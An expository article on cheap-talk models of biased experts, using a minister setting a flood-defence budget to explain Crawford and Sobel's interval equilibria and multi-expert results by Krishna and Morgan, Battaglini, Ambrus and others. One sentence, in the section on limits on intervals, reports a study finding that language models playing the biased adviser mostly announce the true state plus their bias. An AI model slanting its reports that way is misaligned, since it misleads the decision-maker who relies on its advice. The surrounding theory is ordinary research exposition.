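# Consulting Several Biased Experts with Opposing or Independent Interests

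## Why does a single biased expert leave the decision-maker partly uninformed?

Decision-makers often know less than their advisers, who often have interests of their own. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, give the example of investment banks, which advise companies on mergers and share issues from which the banks themselves stand to gain. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much an informed person will reveal when he knows that his words affect someone else's decision, a problem they call strategic communication. One possible remedy is to consult several experts and play them off against each other, but whether that can work depends on what a single expert holds back and why.

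Suppose a minister must set the budget for flood defences, anywhere from nothing to €100 million. The right budget depends on the flood risk, which her adviser knows and she does not. She is the decision-maker and he is the expert. The unknown fact is called the state, written θ, and is measured here by the right budget on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the full €100 million). The adviser always wants to spend somewhat more, θ + b instead of θ, and the gap b is his bias. If b = 1/40, he wants to spend €2.5 million more than the right budget, and the minister knows this.

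The adviser's message to the minister is cheap talk, meaning that he can say anything without penalty, she cannot check it, and it binds nobody. Economists work out what he will say and how she should interpret it by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither gains by changing their own strategy alone, given that she draws sensible conclusions from what she hears. The best outcome for the minister would be full revelation, an equilibrium in which she learns θ exactly. The worst, called a babbling equilibrium, always exists. In it, she ignores everything the adviser says, so he has no reason to fit his words to the facts, and because his words are unrelated to the facts, she is right to ignore them.

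### The model

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what lies between these two outcomes. In the version most common in applications, every state θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely and losses are quadratic. If the minister picks the budget a, she loses (a − θ)² and the adviser loses (a − θ − b)². He observes θ and sends her a message, and then she chooses a. Neither can commit beforehand to how he will report or how she will respond. She therefore picks the average of the states that the message leaves open.

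When b = 0, the adviser can tell the decision-maker the truth, but in a zero-sum game, where her gain is always his loss, nothing he says can help her. According to Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Thomas Schelling had already noted this contrast in 1960, and the cases in between prompted Crawford and Sobel's work.

Suppose the minister takes the adviser at his word. When the right budget is €50 million, he will say €52.5 million and get it. If she subtracts €2.5 million to correct for his known bias, he will say €55 million. Whatever discount she applies, he will add that amount plus another €2.5 million, so no discount gives her the right budget. The same problem arises however the messages are worded. If she could infer the exact state from his message, then in state θ he could send the message for θ + b and get exactly the budget he wants. Honest reporting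 is therefore not an equilibrium, however small the bias.

The argument requires that the adviser be able to exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky gives an example in which the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. An adviser with b = 3/16 will lie in state 0, because a claim of 1/4, if believed, leads to a decision 1/16 above his ideal, while the truth leads to one 3/16 below it. If his bias is below 1/8, even the smallest lie would move the decision further from his ideal than the truth would, so he is honest. A finer grid of states makes smaller lies possible, and on a continuous scale any positive bias gives him a reason to lie.

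### Why he can report only intervals, and why they grow

Suppose that in some equilibrium the minister sometimes picks a low budget y and sometimes a higher budget z. The adviser prefers y when the need is small and z when it is large, and at some state t he is indifferent. With quadratic losses, his ideal budget at t, which is t + b, must then lie halfway between y and z. The adviser leads the minister to choose y only in states up to t, and she sets y equal to the average of those states, so y is at most t. The halfway point is therefore at least b above y, which puts z at least 2b above y.

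Any two budgets that the adviser can bring about are therefore at least 2b apart, so only a finite number fit between 0 and 1. Since he always favours higher budgets in higher states, the states that lead to any one budget form an interval. He can only convey which interval contains the true state. He could do this with words such as "modest", "serious" and "severe" instead of numbers, provided both sides understand where each interval begins and ends.

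The lengths of the intervals follow from the same indifference condition. Suppose two neighbouring intervals meet at t, the lower of length l and the upper of length m. The minister responds to each with its midpoint, t − l/2 or t + m/2. The point halfway between these two budgets is t + (m − l)/4. This must equal t + b, so m = l + 4b, and each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. Intuitively, an adviser who always wants more money speaks against his own interest when he reports a small need, so the minister can interpret that report fairly precisely. She learns less from a report of great need because it serves his interest.

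This growth also limits the number of intervals. The lengths of N intervals must add up to 1, so the first has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N, which must be greater than zero. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum N as −1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number. It also reports that language models acting as the adviser mostly just announce θ + b.

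### A worked case

For the flood adviser, with b = 1/40, the maximum is four intervals, because with five the first would have length zero. The lengths are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the break points lie at 1/10, 3/10 and 6/10. In effect, the adviser reports that the need is under €10 million, between 10 and 30, between 30 and 60, or above 60, and the minister spends €5, 20, 45 or 80 million respectively. When the right budget is exactly €30 million, the adviser would like €32.5 million, which is €12.5 million from both 20 and 45, and this confirms the break point at 30.

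Within an interval of length l, the minister's average squared error is l²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability l. Her expected loss is therefore the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, here 0.1/12, or 0.0083. Without advice it would be 1/12, or 0.083, so even this restricted advice removes nine tenths of the loss.

The minister's remaining error is large compared with the disagreement that causes it. A mean squared error of 0.0083 corresponds to a typical miss of about €9 million, although the adviser wants to overspend by only €2.5 million. The minister would do better to let him set the budget, since her loss would then be only b², or 0.0006. But in the model she cannot commit to this, because once his choice had revealed the true need, she would cut the budget to match it.

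| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Break points | Minister's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 4 | 1/10, 3/10, 6/10 | 0.0083 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 2/15, 7/15 | 0.0159 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 3/10 | 0.0308 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |

The last row gives the bias at which communication fails. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) note in *Noisy talk* that two intervals meet at (1 − 4b)/2, which reaches zero when b = 1/4. An adviser who wants at least €25 million too much therefore reveals nothing when the minister consults him alone.

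The adviser does not benefit from leaving the minister partly uninformed. She corrects for his bias, so the average budget equals the average need in every equilibrium. Blume and colleagues show that the adviser's expected loss equals the minister's plus b². Before he learns the state, he would therefore also prefer her to be better informed, but he cannot make himself believable once he knows it.

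That shared preference matters because the model has several equilibria. With b = 1/40, there are also equilibria with one, two and three intervals. Crawford and Sobel argued informally for expecting the one with the most intervals, which is best for both sides before the adviser learns the need. Wolitzky reports a more formal argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel from 2008, which considers an adviser who finds that no money is needed. In the three-interval equilibrium, the lowest message covers everything up to about 0.23, and the minister responds to it with €11.7 million. The adviser wants only €2.5 million, so he would rather admit that the need is zero and get nothing. That admission ought to be credible because he always wants more than is needed. In the four-interval equilibrium, the lowest message brings him €5 million, which is as far from the amount he wants as zero is, so he gains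 nothing by admitting that the need is zero. Only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes this test. It is a reasonable benchmark, though the model doesn't guarantee that real people will reach it.

The results above also assume that the disagreement is along a single dimension. When it isn't, an expert can be quite informative on questions where his bias favors neither answer. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two goods, knows what each is worth to a buyer who will take at most one, and cares only about making a sale. He cannot credibly praise both, but he has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

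### Free talk, hard evidence and commitment

Everything so far assumes that the expert is free to say anything. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) brings the main alternatives into one framework by varying whether the decision-maker can verify messages and whether the expert can commit himself.

In cheap talk, the decision-maker cannot verify what the expert says, and he cannot commit in advance to what he will report. With hard evidence, the expert can withhold information but cannot forge it. The flood adviser, for example, might have a set of engineers' surveys and be free to show her only some of them. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) summarizes the main insight of the literature on hard evidence, which is that the decision-maker treats any news the expert does not report as bad for him, so even a lone expert ends up disclosing everything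 when she knows the direction of his bias.

Commitment means that the expert binds himself, before the facts are known, to a way of reporting them. For example, he could order a study with a fixed design and commit to publishing whatever it finds. Economists study this case as Bayesian persuasion. As Mezzetti describes it, the expert usually wants the decision-maker to take one particular action whatever the state, and he uses the design of the study to bring that about.

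According to Fréchette and colleagues, theory predicts that commitment has opposite effects depending on whether an expert's messages can be verified. When messages are unverifiable, commitment can add information because an expert who has bound himself to a rule is easier to believe. When they are verifiable, the evidence would have come out anyway, and a binding rule lets him withhold part of it. Real advice often mixes the two types of message. Mezzetti gives the example of news companies, which report opinions they can make up as well as facts they cannot.

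### What a second expert could add

*Cheap Talk* (Krishna and Morgan, 2018) lists some ways a minister who has only talk to rely on can learn more, including a longer exchange with the same expert, a contract with him, or advice from additional experts. Improving the conversation with a single expert can help surprisingly little. Blume and colleagues study a channel that sometimes garbles the message. When the minister hears that the need is small, she has to allow for error, so she responds with a higher figure, closer to what the adviser wants. This makes him willing to be more precise when the need is small. With a bias of b = 1/10 and one message in 126 garbled, her expected loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Noise helps more for biases between 1/4 and 1/2, because it allows some communication where plain talk would convey nothing. But Blume and colleagues also show that no other way of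 relaying the adviser's messages can do better than the right amount of noise, and even then he doesn't reveal everything he knows.

The minister can never catch a lone adviser in a lie, because any false report he might send is one he would send truthfully in some other state. If a second adviser has observed the same flood risk, she can compare their reports. When reports that should agree differ, she knows that someone has lied, even if she cannot tell who, and she can respond in a way that leaves the liar worse off than if he had told the truth. Wolitzky describes an extreme case in which both advisers like one particular budget less than any other. The minister chooses that budget whenever their reports differ, so neither adviser gains by lying if the other is honest. Wolitzky adds that assuming such a budget exists is not necessarily realistic.

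The difficulty is that experts usually know about each other, so each shapes his advice with the other in mind. Hawks, for example, may give more extreme advice if they expect doves to be heard as well. Krishna and Morgan point out that a decision-maker would surely gain from consulting two experts in secret, each unaware of the other. In their model, where the experts know about each other and speak in turn, the second helps only if the two want to pull the decision in opposite directions and at least one is moderate enough.

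## When does a second expert who answers the first help?

Krishna and Morgan add a second adviser to Crawford and Sobel's setting. Both advisers know exactly how much the flood defences need. The first advises the minister in public, the second hears this and gives his own advice, and then the minister decides. Each adviser speaks once, and everyone knows both advisers' biases.

Krishna and Morgan give both advisers the same information, so the second would be no help if the first were honest. They do this so that any improvement must come from how each adviser's presence changes the other's incentives. Real experts also know different things, which is a separate reason to consult several.

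Equilibrium is more demanding when the advisers speak in turn, because the second adviser's reply must be the best one for him after anything the first might say, including a lie. The minister can therefore count on the second adviser to contradict a lie only if that adviser gains by doing so.

Babbling is still an equilibrium with two advisers, and there are many others in which the advisers reveal only part of what they know. Most of what follows concerns the best equilibrium for the minister, which real people may not reach. Krishna and Morgan suggest thinking of her as choosing a language. She announces in advance how she will interpret each pair of statements, and the announcement is valid only if her interpretation is correct when the advisers respond in their own interest.

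### Two advisers who both want more

Suppose the minister keeps the adviser who wants €2.5 million too much (b = 1/40) and also consults a contractor who wants €11.1 million too much (b = 1/9). If she consults only the adviser, she can learn which of four intervals contains the need, and her expected loss is 0.0083. If she consults only the contractor, she can learn just whether the need is above or below €27.8 million, and her expected loss is 0.0332.

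If neither man knew about the other, she could combine their reports into five intervals and reduce the loss slightly, to 0.0081. Once they know about each other, this no longer works, because the adviser starts to exaggerate. The contractor's report splits the interval from €10 million to €30 million, which lowers the next budget above €5 million from €20 million to €18.9 million. When the need is just under €10 million, the adviser wants about €12.5 million, which is now closer to the next budget than to €5 million.

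The minister might use a simpler rule and believe the lower figure. Neither man could then raise the budget alone, so honesty would be an equilibrium if they reported simultaneously. But if they speak in turn and the need is €50 million, the adviser can say 52, and the contractor, who also wants more than 50, will say 52 too.

She can't use the contractor's greed to deter the adviser from telling small lies either. Suppose that after hearing 52 she would give in to a demand for 65, which the adviser would hate. The contractor would then demand 65 whenever he heard 52, even when the need really was 52, and she would overspend. So with two advisers who lean the same way, the minister cannot learn the need exactly, and only a limited number of budgets can occur, as with a lone adviser.

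More surprisingly, she does worse if she pays attention to the contractor. In the best equilibrium that uses both men's statements, the intervals meet at €1.4 million, €12.8 million and €34.2 million. Her expected loss is then 0.0247, about three times her loss with the adviser alone.

The reason is that each interval must be longer than the one below it by at least 4b, where b is the smaller bias. Two neighbouring intervals meet at some need t, with a lower budget below t and a higher one above it. If the adviser, who has the smaller bias, preferred the higher budget at t, the contractor would too, because he wants even more. Both would also prefer it when the need was slightly below t, so the first to speak could send the message meant for a slightly greater need, and the other would go along with it. The adviser must therefore like the lower budget at least as much as the higher one at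 every meeting point. The minimum difference of 4b then follows by the same arithmetic as for a lone adviser.

The adviser alone achieves that minimum at every step, so adding the contractor can only make the intervals grow faster. In the example, the contractor marks the boundary at €34.2 million, and the interval above it is longer than the one below by four times his bias. This leaves everything from €34.2 million to €100 million in a single interval and squeezes the lower ones towards zero. Krishna and Morgan compare the effect to Gresham's law, with bad advice driving out good. It occurs whether the two biases are close together or far apart.

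The minister can still protect herself by treating one of the experts as babbling, so the best equilibrium with two experts is never worse than the best with one, as Gick (2008) notes in *Cheap Talk Equilibria*. She loses 0.0247 if she gives weight to both. Before the need is known, all three would prefer her to listen only to the adviser, including the contractor, who also suffers from her ignorance.

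Krishna and Morgan prove this only for equilibria in which a greater need never leads to a smaller budget, and other equilibria exist. In one of their examples, the first adviser wants €6.9 million too much and the second €15 million too much. The minister spends €19 million when the need is between €10 million and €28 million, but only €14.75 million when it is between €28 million and €34 million. At a need of €30 million, the minister and both advisers would prefer €19 million to €14.75 million, but the first adviser can't ask for it because the second would then hold out for €67 million and get it. The minister's loss is 0.0271 in this equilibrium and 0.0219 with the milder adviser alone, so this equilibrium gives her no reason to consult the second adviser.

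### Two advisers who pull in opposite directions

Now suppose one adviser is an engineer who wants to spend €8.3 million too much (b = 1/12) and the other is a treasury official who wants to spend €8.3 million too little (b = −1/12). The engineer alone can tell the minister only whether the need is above or below €33.3 million. The official alone can tell her only whether it is above or below €66.7 million. The minister's expected loss is 0.028 in either case.

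Together the two experts can divide the scale into three intervals, with boundaries at 2/9 and 7/9, or about €22 million and €78 million. The engineer says whether the need is under €22 million, and the official says whether it is over €78 million. The minister can believe either admission because it goes against the speaker's interest. If neither man makes one, she spends €50 million.

With the engineer alone, "more than a little" covered two thirds of the scale. Now the official will speak up if the need is very high, so the vague middle interval covers only five ninths. Each man shortens the range over which the other can exaggerate. A small drawback is that the engineer's boundary moves down from 33 to 22, because claiming greater need now brings €50 million instead of €67 million and so is more tempting. Even so, the minister's expected loss falls to 0.016. The arrangement works whichever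 expert speaks first.

She can do far better than this if she uses the second speaker to check the first. Suppose the official speaks first and the engineer, who this time wants €10 million too much, answers him. The minister normally accepts the official's figure. If the engineer asks for more, she considers whether he would benefit from getting his way if the official had told the truth. If he would, she ignores him. Miura (2012) sets out this test for a "self-serving" reply in *Strategic Communication Games*, taking the idea from Krishna and Morgan.

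Suppose the need is €50 million and the official says so. The engineer wants €60 million. If he asks for 60, or any other amount between 50 and 70, his reply is self-serving and has no effect. Asking for 70 would pass the test, but 70 is as far from 60 as 50 is, so he gains nothing and agrees with the official.

If the official says 45 instead, the range of self-serving replies moves down with his figure and runs from 45 to 65. The engineer can now ask for €65 million and be believed. He much prefers this to 45, because it is only 5 away from what he wants. By trying to save money, the official has made the minister overspend by €15 million. A bigger lie does no better, since if the official says 35, the engineer can ask for exactly 60. The official also has no wish to overstate the need, so he does best by telling the truth, and the minister learns the exact need.

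In general, when the second speaker has a positive bias b, the minister ignores any reply that exceeds the first figure by less than 2b. If the first figure is right, the second speaker wants b more than that, so he gains from any increase smaller than 2b and loses from any larger one. He would therefore demand an increase large enough for the minister to heed only if the first figure were too low.

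### Where the check runs out

An objection is believable only if it is at least 2b higher than the first speaker's figure. The minister would never spend more than €100 million, because no state requires more, so an engineer who wants €10 million too much can check the official only on figures up to €80 million. In the equilibrium that Krishna and Morgan construct, the minister learns every state below 1 − 2b (€80 million here) exactly. Above that point she learns only that the need is high, and spends the average of the remaining range, €90 million.

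No other rule could entirely remove the problem at the top of the scale. Suppose the need is €95 million and the official says 94. To deter him, the minister must be willing to spend 95 or more if the engineer objects. But if the need really were 94, the engineer would prefer any budget between 94 and 100 to 94, so he would object then too, and the minister could not learn that the need was 94. Krishna and Morgan prove that two experts who each speak once can never reveal every state on a scale with limits, whichever way they are biased. On a scale without an upper limit, the minister can always respond to an objection with a higher budget, and Miura notes that the same test then reveals everything.

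The improvement is large even on a limited scale. The minister's expected loss is (2b)³/12, where b is the second speaker's bias and must be below 1/2.

| Second speaker's bias b | States she learns exactly | Loss with him alone | Loss when he answers an opposing expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | below 0.95 | 0.0083 | 0.00001 |
| 1/10 | below 0.80 | 0.0308 | 0.0007 |
| 1/4 | below 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.0104 |
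| 2/5 | below 0.20 | 0.0833 | 0.0427 |
| 1/2 | none | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

With two advisers who are each off by 1/12, the loss would be 0.0004, compared with 0.016 in the equilibrium with three intervals. In the third and fourth rows, an engineer who wants €25 million too much is useless on his own, but when he answers an official who leans the other way, the minister learns the lower half of the scale exactly. The gain over a lone expert is general, because the top interval a lone expert leaves is always longer than 2b.

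The first speaker's bias does not appear in the formula. The result is the same whether the official wants to spend a little less than the right amount or nothing at all, as long as he dislikes overspending. He stays honest because the engineer will object if he understates the need, and that objection will raise the budget. The engineer's moderation matters much more. The more moderate he is, the smaller the increase he has to demand to be believed, and the further up the scale his objection keeps the official honest.

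All of this depends on the minister's threat to spend €65 million if the engineer disagrees with the official. In equilibrium the two men always agree, so she never has to carry out the threat, but both must be sure that she would. If the official thinks she might instead choose an amount between their two figures, he has a reason to shade his own, and nothing that happens in equilibrium would correct his belief.

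### Extremists and the order of speaking

An expert with a bias of 1/2 or more is an extremist. Such an engineer wants at least €50 million more than is needed, so even when the need is zero, he likes a budget of €100 million at least as well as no budget. Any increase benefits him, so every request for more money is self-serving.

If the official is also an extremist, the minister learns nothing from the two men. Suppose she did learn the exact need over some range around €40 million. After the official said 40, the engineer could have no way of obtaining a higher budget, because he would always use it. The same would be true after the official said 39. So when the need was 40, the official could say 39 and get a lower budget, and his figures would no longer be reliable. Reports that only place the need within an interval fail too, because at each boundary between intervals one of the men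 would have to be indifferent between the two budgets, and an extremist never is. Krishna and Morgan call this the crossfire effect, after an American television programme that set a right-wing extremist against a left-wing one. This result, like theirs on experts who lean the same way, applies to equilibria in which the budget never falls as the need rises.

One moderate expert can be enough for the minister to learn something, but he may have to speak second. In Krishna and Morgan's example, the official is an extremist with b = −1/2 and the engineer is a moderate with b = 1/3. Neither would reveal anything alone. If the official speaks first and the engineer answers, the minister learns every state below 1/3, and her loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0247. If the engineer speaks first, the minister learns nothing. The engineer can exaggerate freely because only the official could correct him,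 and the official would ask for a cut whatever the state was.

A minister who has to hear from a zealot should hear from him first and let someone more moderate reply, even though intuition suggests that the most partisan expert needs the closest questioning and should come last. The order matters less when both experts are moderate. Krishna and Morgan state that when the experts have opposing biases, there are equilibria in which they behave the same way in either order and the minister is still better off than with either alone. They also expect their construction to work with more than two experts, as long as the mildest does not speak first, but they leave open whether a larger group could do better.

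### Letting the first expert reply

In the published 2001 version of their paper, Krishna and Morgan consider a longer exchange in which the first expert can reply to the second. When the two experts are biased in opposite directions, this rebuttal can lead them to reveal all their information to the minister.

The rebuttal works because the two men can check each other at opposite ends of the scale and together cover all of it. Suppose again that the engineer wants €10 million too much and the official €10 million too little. When the engineer has the last word, he can challenge figures up to €80 million, as above. When the official has the last word, the minister likewise ignores any request for a cut of less than €20 million, so the official can challenge any figure from €20 million upwards.

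One way to combine the two checks is to choose a dividing point that both men can reach, say €50 million. The official speaks first. If he names a figure of 50 or less, the engineer may challenge it, and the discussion ends. If he says the need is above 50, the engineer names the figure and the official may challenge it.

Suppose the need is 60. If the official names 50 to save money, the engineer asks for 70 and gets it. If the official says the need is above 50, the engineer might be tempted to name 65 but names 60, because the official would answer 65 by asking for 45, which is at least 20 lower and closer to the 50 he wants, and the minister would agree.

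The official also gains nothing by misdirecting the discussion. If the need is 40 and he says it is above 50, the engineer can still name 40, and the official has no believable challenge that would leave him better off. At every level of need, neither of them can do better by lying.

For this to work, the dividing point must be high enough to leave the official room for a cut and low enough to leave the engineer room for an increase. If the biases are b₁ < 0 < b₂, it must lie between 2|b₁| and 1 − 2b₂. Such a point exists when |b₁| + b₂ is at most 1/2. Two advisers biased by €25 million each in opposite directions just meet the condition. Either alone would tell the minister nothing. A single reply would reveal only half of the scale, but with a rebuttal she can learn the need exactly, whatever it is.

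A rebuttal does not achieve this when both experts lean the same way. Suppose the adviser and the contractor both want a bigger budget, the true need is €50 million, and the adviser reports €51 million. The contractor has no reason to bring the figure back down. He could push it high enough to make the adviser regret the lie, but the adviser now has the last word and will talk the budget back down if he can. If he can't, the contractor could have obtained the same excessive budget when the need really was €51 million, and he would have done so. Small exaggerations therefore go unpunished however the minister interprets the exchange, and extra rounds of talk help only when one of the experts wants to object.

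The longer exchange has the same weakness as the shorter one. Full revelation is the best of many equilibria, and it requires the minister to interpret each challenge by a rule that both men understand and expect her to follow. If they expect her to ignore them, a rebuttal adds a third statement that she ignores.

### Several issues, and experts who make mistakes

On a single scale, two experts lean either the same way or in opposite directions. With two issues, there are cases in between. Miura gives the example of taxes on wine and whisky. Two experts may disagree about how heavily to tax alcohol overall, and if that were the only question, one could gain only if the other lost. But they may both be happy with a lower tax on wine and a higher one on whisky than would be best for the public.

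The test for self-serving replies does not detect compromises that benefit both experts. The first expert misreports slightly, and the second replies with a recommendation that passes the test and leaves both better off than the truth would. Miura shows that on two unlimited scales, the original test gives full revelation only if the experts' biases point in exactly opposite directions.

He proposes a stricter test, in which the decision-maker also disregards the second expert's reply if it moves away from the first expert's recommendation in a direction the first expert would welcome. She can then learn everything whenever the angle between the two biases is at least 90 degrees.

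When the angle between the biases is below 90 degrees, no rule works. The first expert can benefit by shifting his report slightly towards what the second one wants. The second will endorse the shifted report however the decision-maker would respond to an objection, because the shift moves her decision closer to his ideal. The distinction between like and opposing biases therefore still applies with several issues, and the boundary is a right angle. These results assume quadratic losses. *Sequential cheap talks* (Kawai, 2015) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for full revelation when two experts speak in turn on several issues, and Miura reports that an earlier version of that work reaches full revelation under opposing biases for a wider class of preferences.

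Errors are a more serious problem in practice. In Miura's model, the decision-maker can still learn everything if there is a small chance that the second expert knows nothing, provided that the first always knows the truth. It is different if each expert observes the truth with his own small error. Two honest reports will then usually differ a little, and the minister's rule responds abruptly to differences. When the official says 50, a reply of €69.9 million has no effect, but a reply of €70 million sets the budget. Such a rule suits experts who never disagree by accident, but most real experts sometimes do.

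### Should the second expert hear the first at all?

Krishna and Morgan assume that the experts report publicly, one after the other. A minister could instead ask for both reports at once, and some related models suggest that she should. In *Advice from Multiple Experts*, Li studies an example in which each expert knows his own bias but the decision-maker does not. Two experts are still better than one in this example, and the decision-maker learns most when they report simultaneously, less when they report in turn, and least when the second can only choose whether to block the first one's message.

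*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) finds a similar ranking for a different problem, in which a judge hears two speakers and wants to know which is the real expert and which is a quack. Simultaneous reports help her tell them apart at least as well as any other order of speaking. For some cases in the model, letting the second speaker hear the first leaves the judge strictly worse off in every equilibrium where the reports are truthful.

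The ranking can change when lying uses up resources. In *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022), a bigger lie uses up more of them. A manager might, for example, take staff away from productive work to fabricate data. The organization then wants its advisers to waste as little as possible on influencing the decision, and it also wants an arrangement that they cannot undermine by colluding. Hearing advisers with opposed interests publicly and in turn is the only arrangement that meets both aims without more consultation than necessary.

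## Can two experts who report at the same time reveal the whole truth?

Suppose the minister asks each adviser for a sealed letter and opens both letters together. Neither adviser can then adjust his figure in response to the other's. This changes what she can learn, and it reverses the result when both advisers are biased in the same direction.

### Two advisers who both want more

The minister again consults the adviser, who wants €2.5 million too much, and the contractor, who wants €11.1 million too much. She announces that she will spend the lower of their two figures. This rule failed when the two men spoke in turn, because the contractor could repeat the adviser's exaggeration. If they report in sealed letters instead, neither can raise the budget by lying if the other is honest. He can only lower it, which he doesn't want, so there is an equilibrium in which both are honest and she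 learns exactly how much is needed.

The size of the biases makes no difference here. A contractor who wants the full €100 million whatever the need is as useful as one with a mild bias. So this pair is the easiest to handle when the minister consults them at the same time, even though consulting them in turn told her no more than the less biased contractor would have alone.

The rule does not penalise exaggeration. If the contractor writes 50, the adviser gets 50 whether he writes 50, 60 or 100, so he is honest only because he gains nothing by lying. Small errors are enough to give him a reason to lie. If each man's estimate may be off by up to €1 million, the adviser would rather have the contractor's figure count than the lower of the two, so he writes 100 and leaves the decision to the contractor, who reasons in the same way. Battaglini (1999), in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional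 Cheap Talk*, notes that the honest equilibrium does not survive even a tiny probability of mistakes. The two men could also agree beforehand to write 52.

### Two advisers who pull in opposite directions

Now suppose the official wants €10 million too little and the engineer €10 million too much. The official writes €45 million and the engineer writes €50 million. The minister must choose a budget that rewards neither man for lying.

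If the need is 50, the official has lied, and he prefers any budget between 30 and 50 to the right one. If the need is 45, the engineer has lied, and he prefers any budget between 45 and 65 to the right one. She cannot tell who lied, so she has to avoid both ranges by spending at most 30 or at least 65. If both men expect her to do this, neither gains by lying alone. Disagreement is harmless when the official's figure is the higher of the two, because any budget between the figures leaves whichever man lied worse off than if he had told the truth.

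*Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) turns this reasoning into a general test. The test uses the set of decisions that each expert prefers to the right one in each state. Full revelation is impossible if, for some pair of states, one expert's set in one state and the other expert's set in the other state together cover every available decision. Otherwise, the decision-maker always has a response that deters both experts, and full revelation is possible.

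On a scale from 0 to 1, the test gives an exact limit. Let b₁ be the size of the official's bias and b₂ the size of the engineer's, and suppose the official writes s and the engineer writes a higher figure t. The official's set runs from t − 2b₁ to t, and the engineer's runs from s to s + 2b₂. Since s < t, the sets overlap and together cover everything from t − 2b₁ to s + 2b₂. They cover the whole scale if t < 2b₁ and s > 1 − 2b₂. Such figures exist exactly when 1 − 2b₂ < 2b₁, that is, when b₁ + b₂ > 1/2.

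The minister can therefore learn everything if and only if the two biases add up to at most 1/2, or €50 million. Battaglini had found the same limit by a different proof. If each man is biased by €30 million, letters that give 45 and 50 leave her with no good response, because the official would welcome anything below 50 and the engineer anything above 45. An extremist's bias reaches the limit by itself, so full revelation is impossible with him and any opponent. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when the combined bias exceeds the limit, every equilibrium has a whole range of states in which the decision misses the right one by at least some fixed amount.

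The same limit of 1/2 applied when the experts spoke in turn and the first could reply to the second. The comparison on a limited scale follows.

| Can the minister learn every state? | Each speaks once, in turn | In turn, with a rebuttal | At the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like biases | no | no | yes, whatever their size |
| Opposing biases | no | if they add up to at most 1/2 | if they add up to at most 1/2 |

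### Large penalties for small disagreements

The minister's response is harshest when the official and the engineer almost agree. If they write €49.9 million and €50 million, she must spend at most €30 million or at least €69.9 million, so a €100,000 difference between their letters changes the budget by nearly €20 million.

To justify spending 30, she would have to believe that the need is about 30, although neither man reported a number close to that. The definition of equilibrium allows this belief because the two men never disagree in equilibrium. But a real minister who received two such letters would probably assume that someone had made a mistake, and spend about 50.

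Battaglini makes the objection precise by giving each expert a small chance of seeing a random figure unrelated to the state, without knowing it. The experts now sometimes disagree, and the minister has to interpret their disagreements sensibly. In the simplest case, each is equally likely to be wrong, so she spends roughly the average of the two figures. If the need is 50 and the other expert reports 50, the engineer can report 60 and get about 55. Battaglini proves that on a single issue, no fully revealing equilibrium with truthful reports survives such errors, whatever the biases, and that when both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind survives.

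She may still get very close to the truth. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, keep the small chance of a random error but ask each expert for only part of the answer. They choose the parts so that every combination of replies makes sense and a false reply leads her far from the truth.

For the flood budget, such a code could divide the scale into 100 steps of €1 million, numbered 00 to 99. The official reports the last digit of the step that contains the need. The engineer adds the step's two digits and reports the last digit of the sum. If the need is €47.3 million, the official says 7 and the engineer says 1, because 4 + 7 = 11. Only step 47 fits both replies.

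If the official says 8 to save a little, the only step that fits is 38, and the budget falls by €9 million. If he says 6, the budget rises to step 56. Any false reply by either man moves the budget by at least €9 million, so neither will lie if his bias, in either direction, is €4 million or less. The minister learns the need to within a step, and she can interpret every pair of replies she receives. Ambrus and Lu show that if the scale is long enough compared with the biases, she can come as close to full revelation as she likes as the chance of error shrinks. They present this as a procedure that a decision-maker could set up, since the parts do not correspond to anything experts would naturally talk about.

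The code works badly with the more ordinary kind of error, in which both experts are slightly off. If the need is €48 million and the official sees 47.99 while the engineer sees 48.01, their replies are 7 and 2. The minister concludes that the step is 57 and overspends by more than €9 million. An expert near the edge of a step may therefore prefer to depart from the code, and Ambrus and Lu point out that such departures can spread until the code no longer works at all. Under some conditions, they repair it with a neutral mediator or an earlier round of talk in which one expert proposes where the steps should begin. They do not know in general how much a single round of direct talk can achieve with errors of this kind.

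### Open and closed rules in Congress

Political scientists who study the United States Congress disagreed about which threats are believable. Congressional committees know more than the full chamber about the bills they handle, and their members often want something different. Under an open rule, the chamber can amend a bill as it pleases, so the committee's advice is cheap talk. Under a closed rule, the chamber must either accept one committee member's proposal or keep the status quo, and a second member can only comment.

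Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued in 1989 that when a committee contains opposing interests, the closed rule brings out more information, but the resulting policy leans towards the proposer. They also argued that more extreme members reveal less under either rule. Krishna and Morgan disputed this in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001). They found that the closed rule can never produce a fully informed decision, but the open rule can, and so can an intermediate rule under which the chamber chooses between two members' proposals and the status quo.

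Under the closed rule, if the status quo is far from the right policy, the proposer can ask for more than is right, and the chamber will accept because its only alternative is worse. For a committee with a single viewpoint, however, Krishna and Morgan agree that the closed rule is more informative, and they find that the extra information more than makes up for the slant in the policy.

*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) compares the two accounts before testing them in the laboratory. In its version of the model, the two members have biases of the same size b in opposite directions. The equilibrium that Krishna and Morgan chose leaves the chamber fully informed for every b up to 1/4, which again limits the sum of the two biases' sizes to 1/2. Gilligan and Krehbiel chose a different equilibrium of the same game, in which the chamber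 gets steadily less information as b grows.

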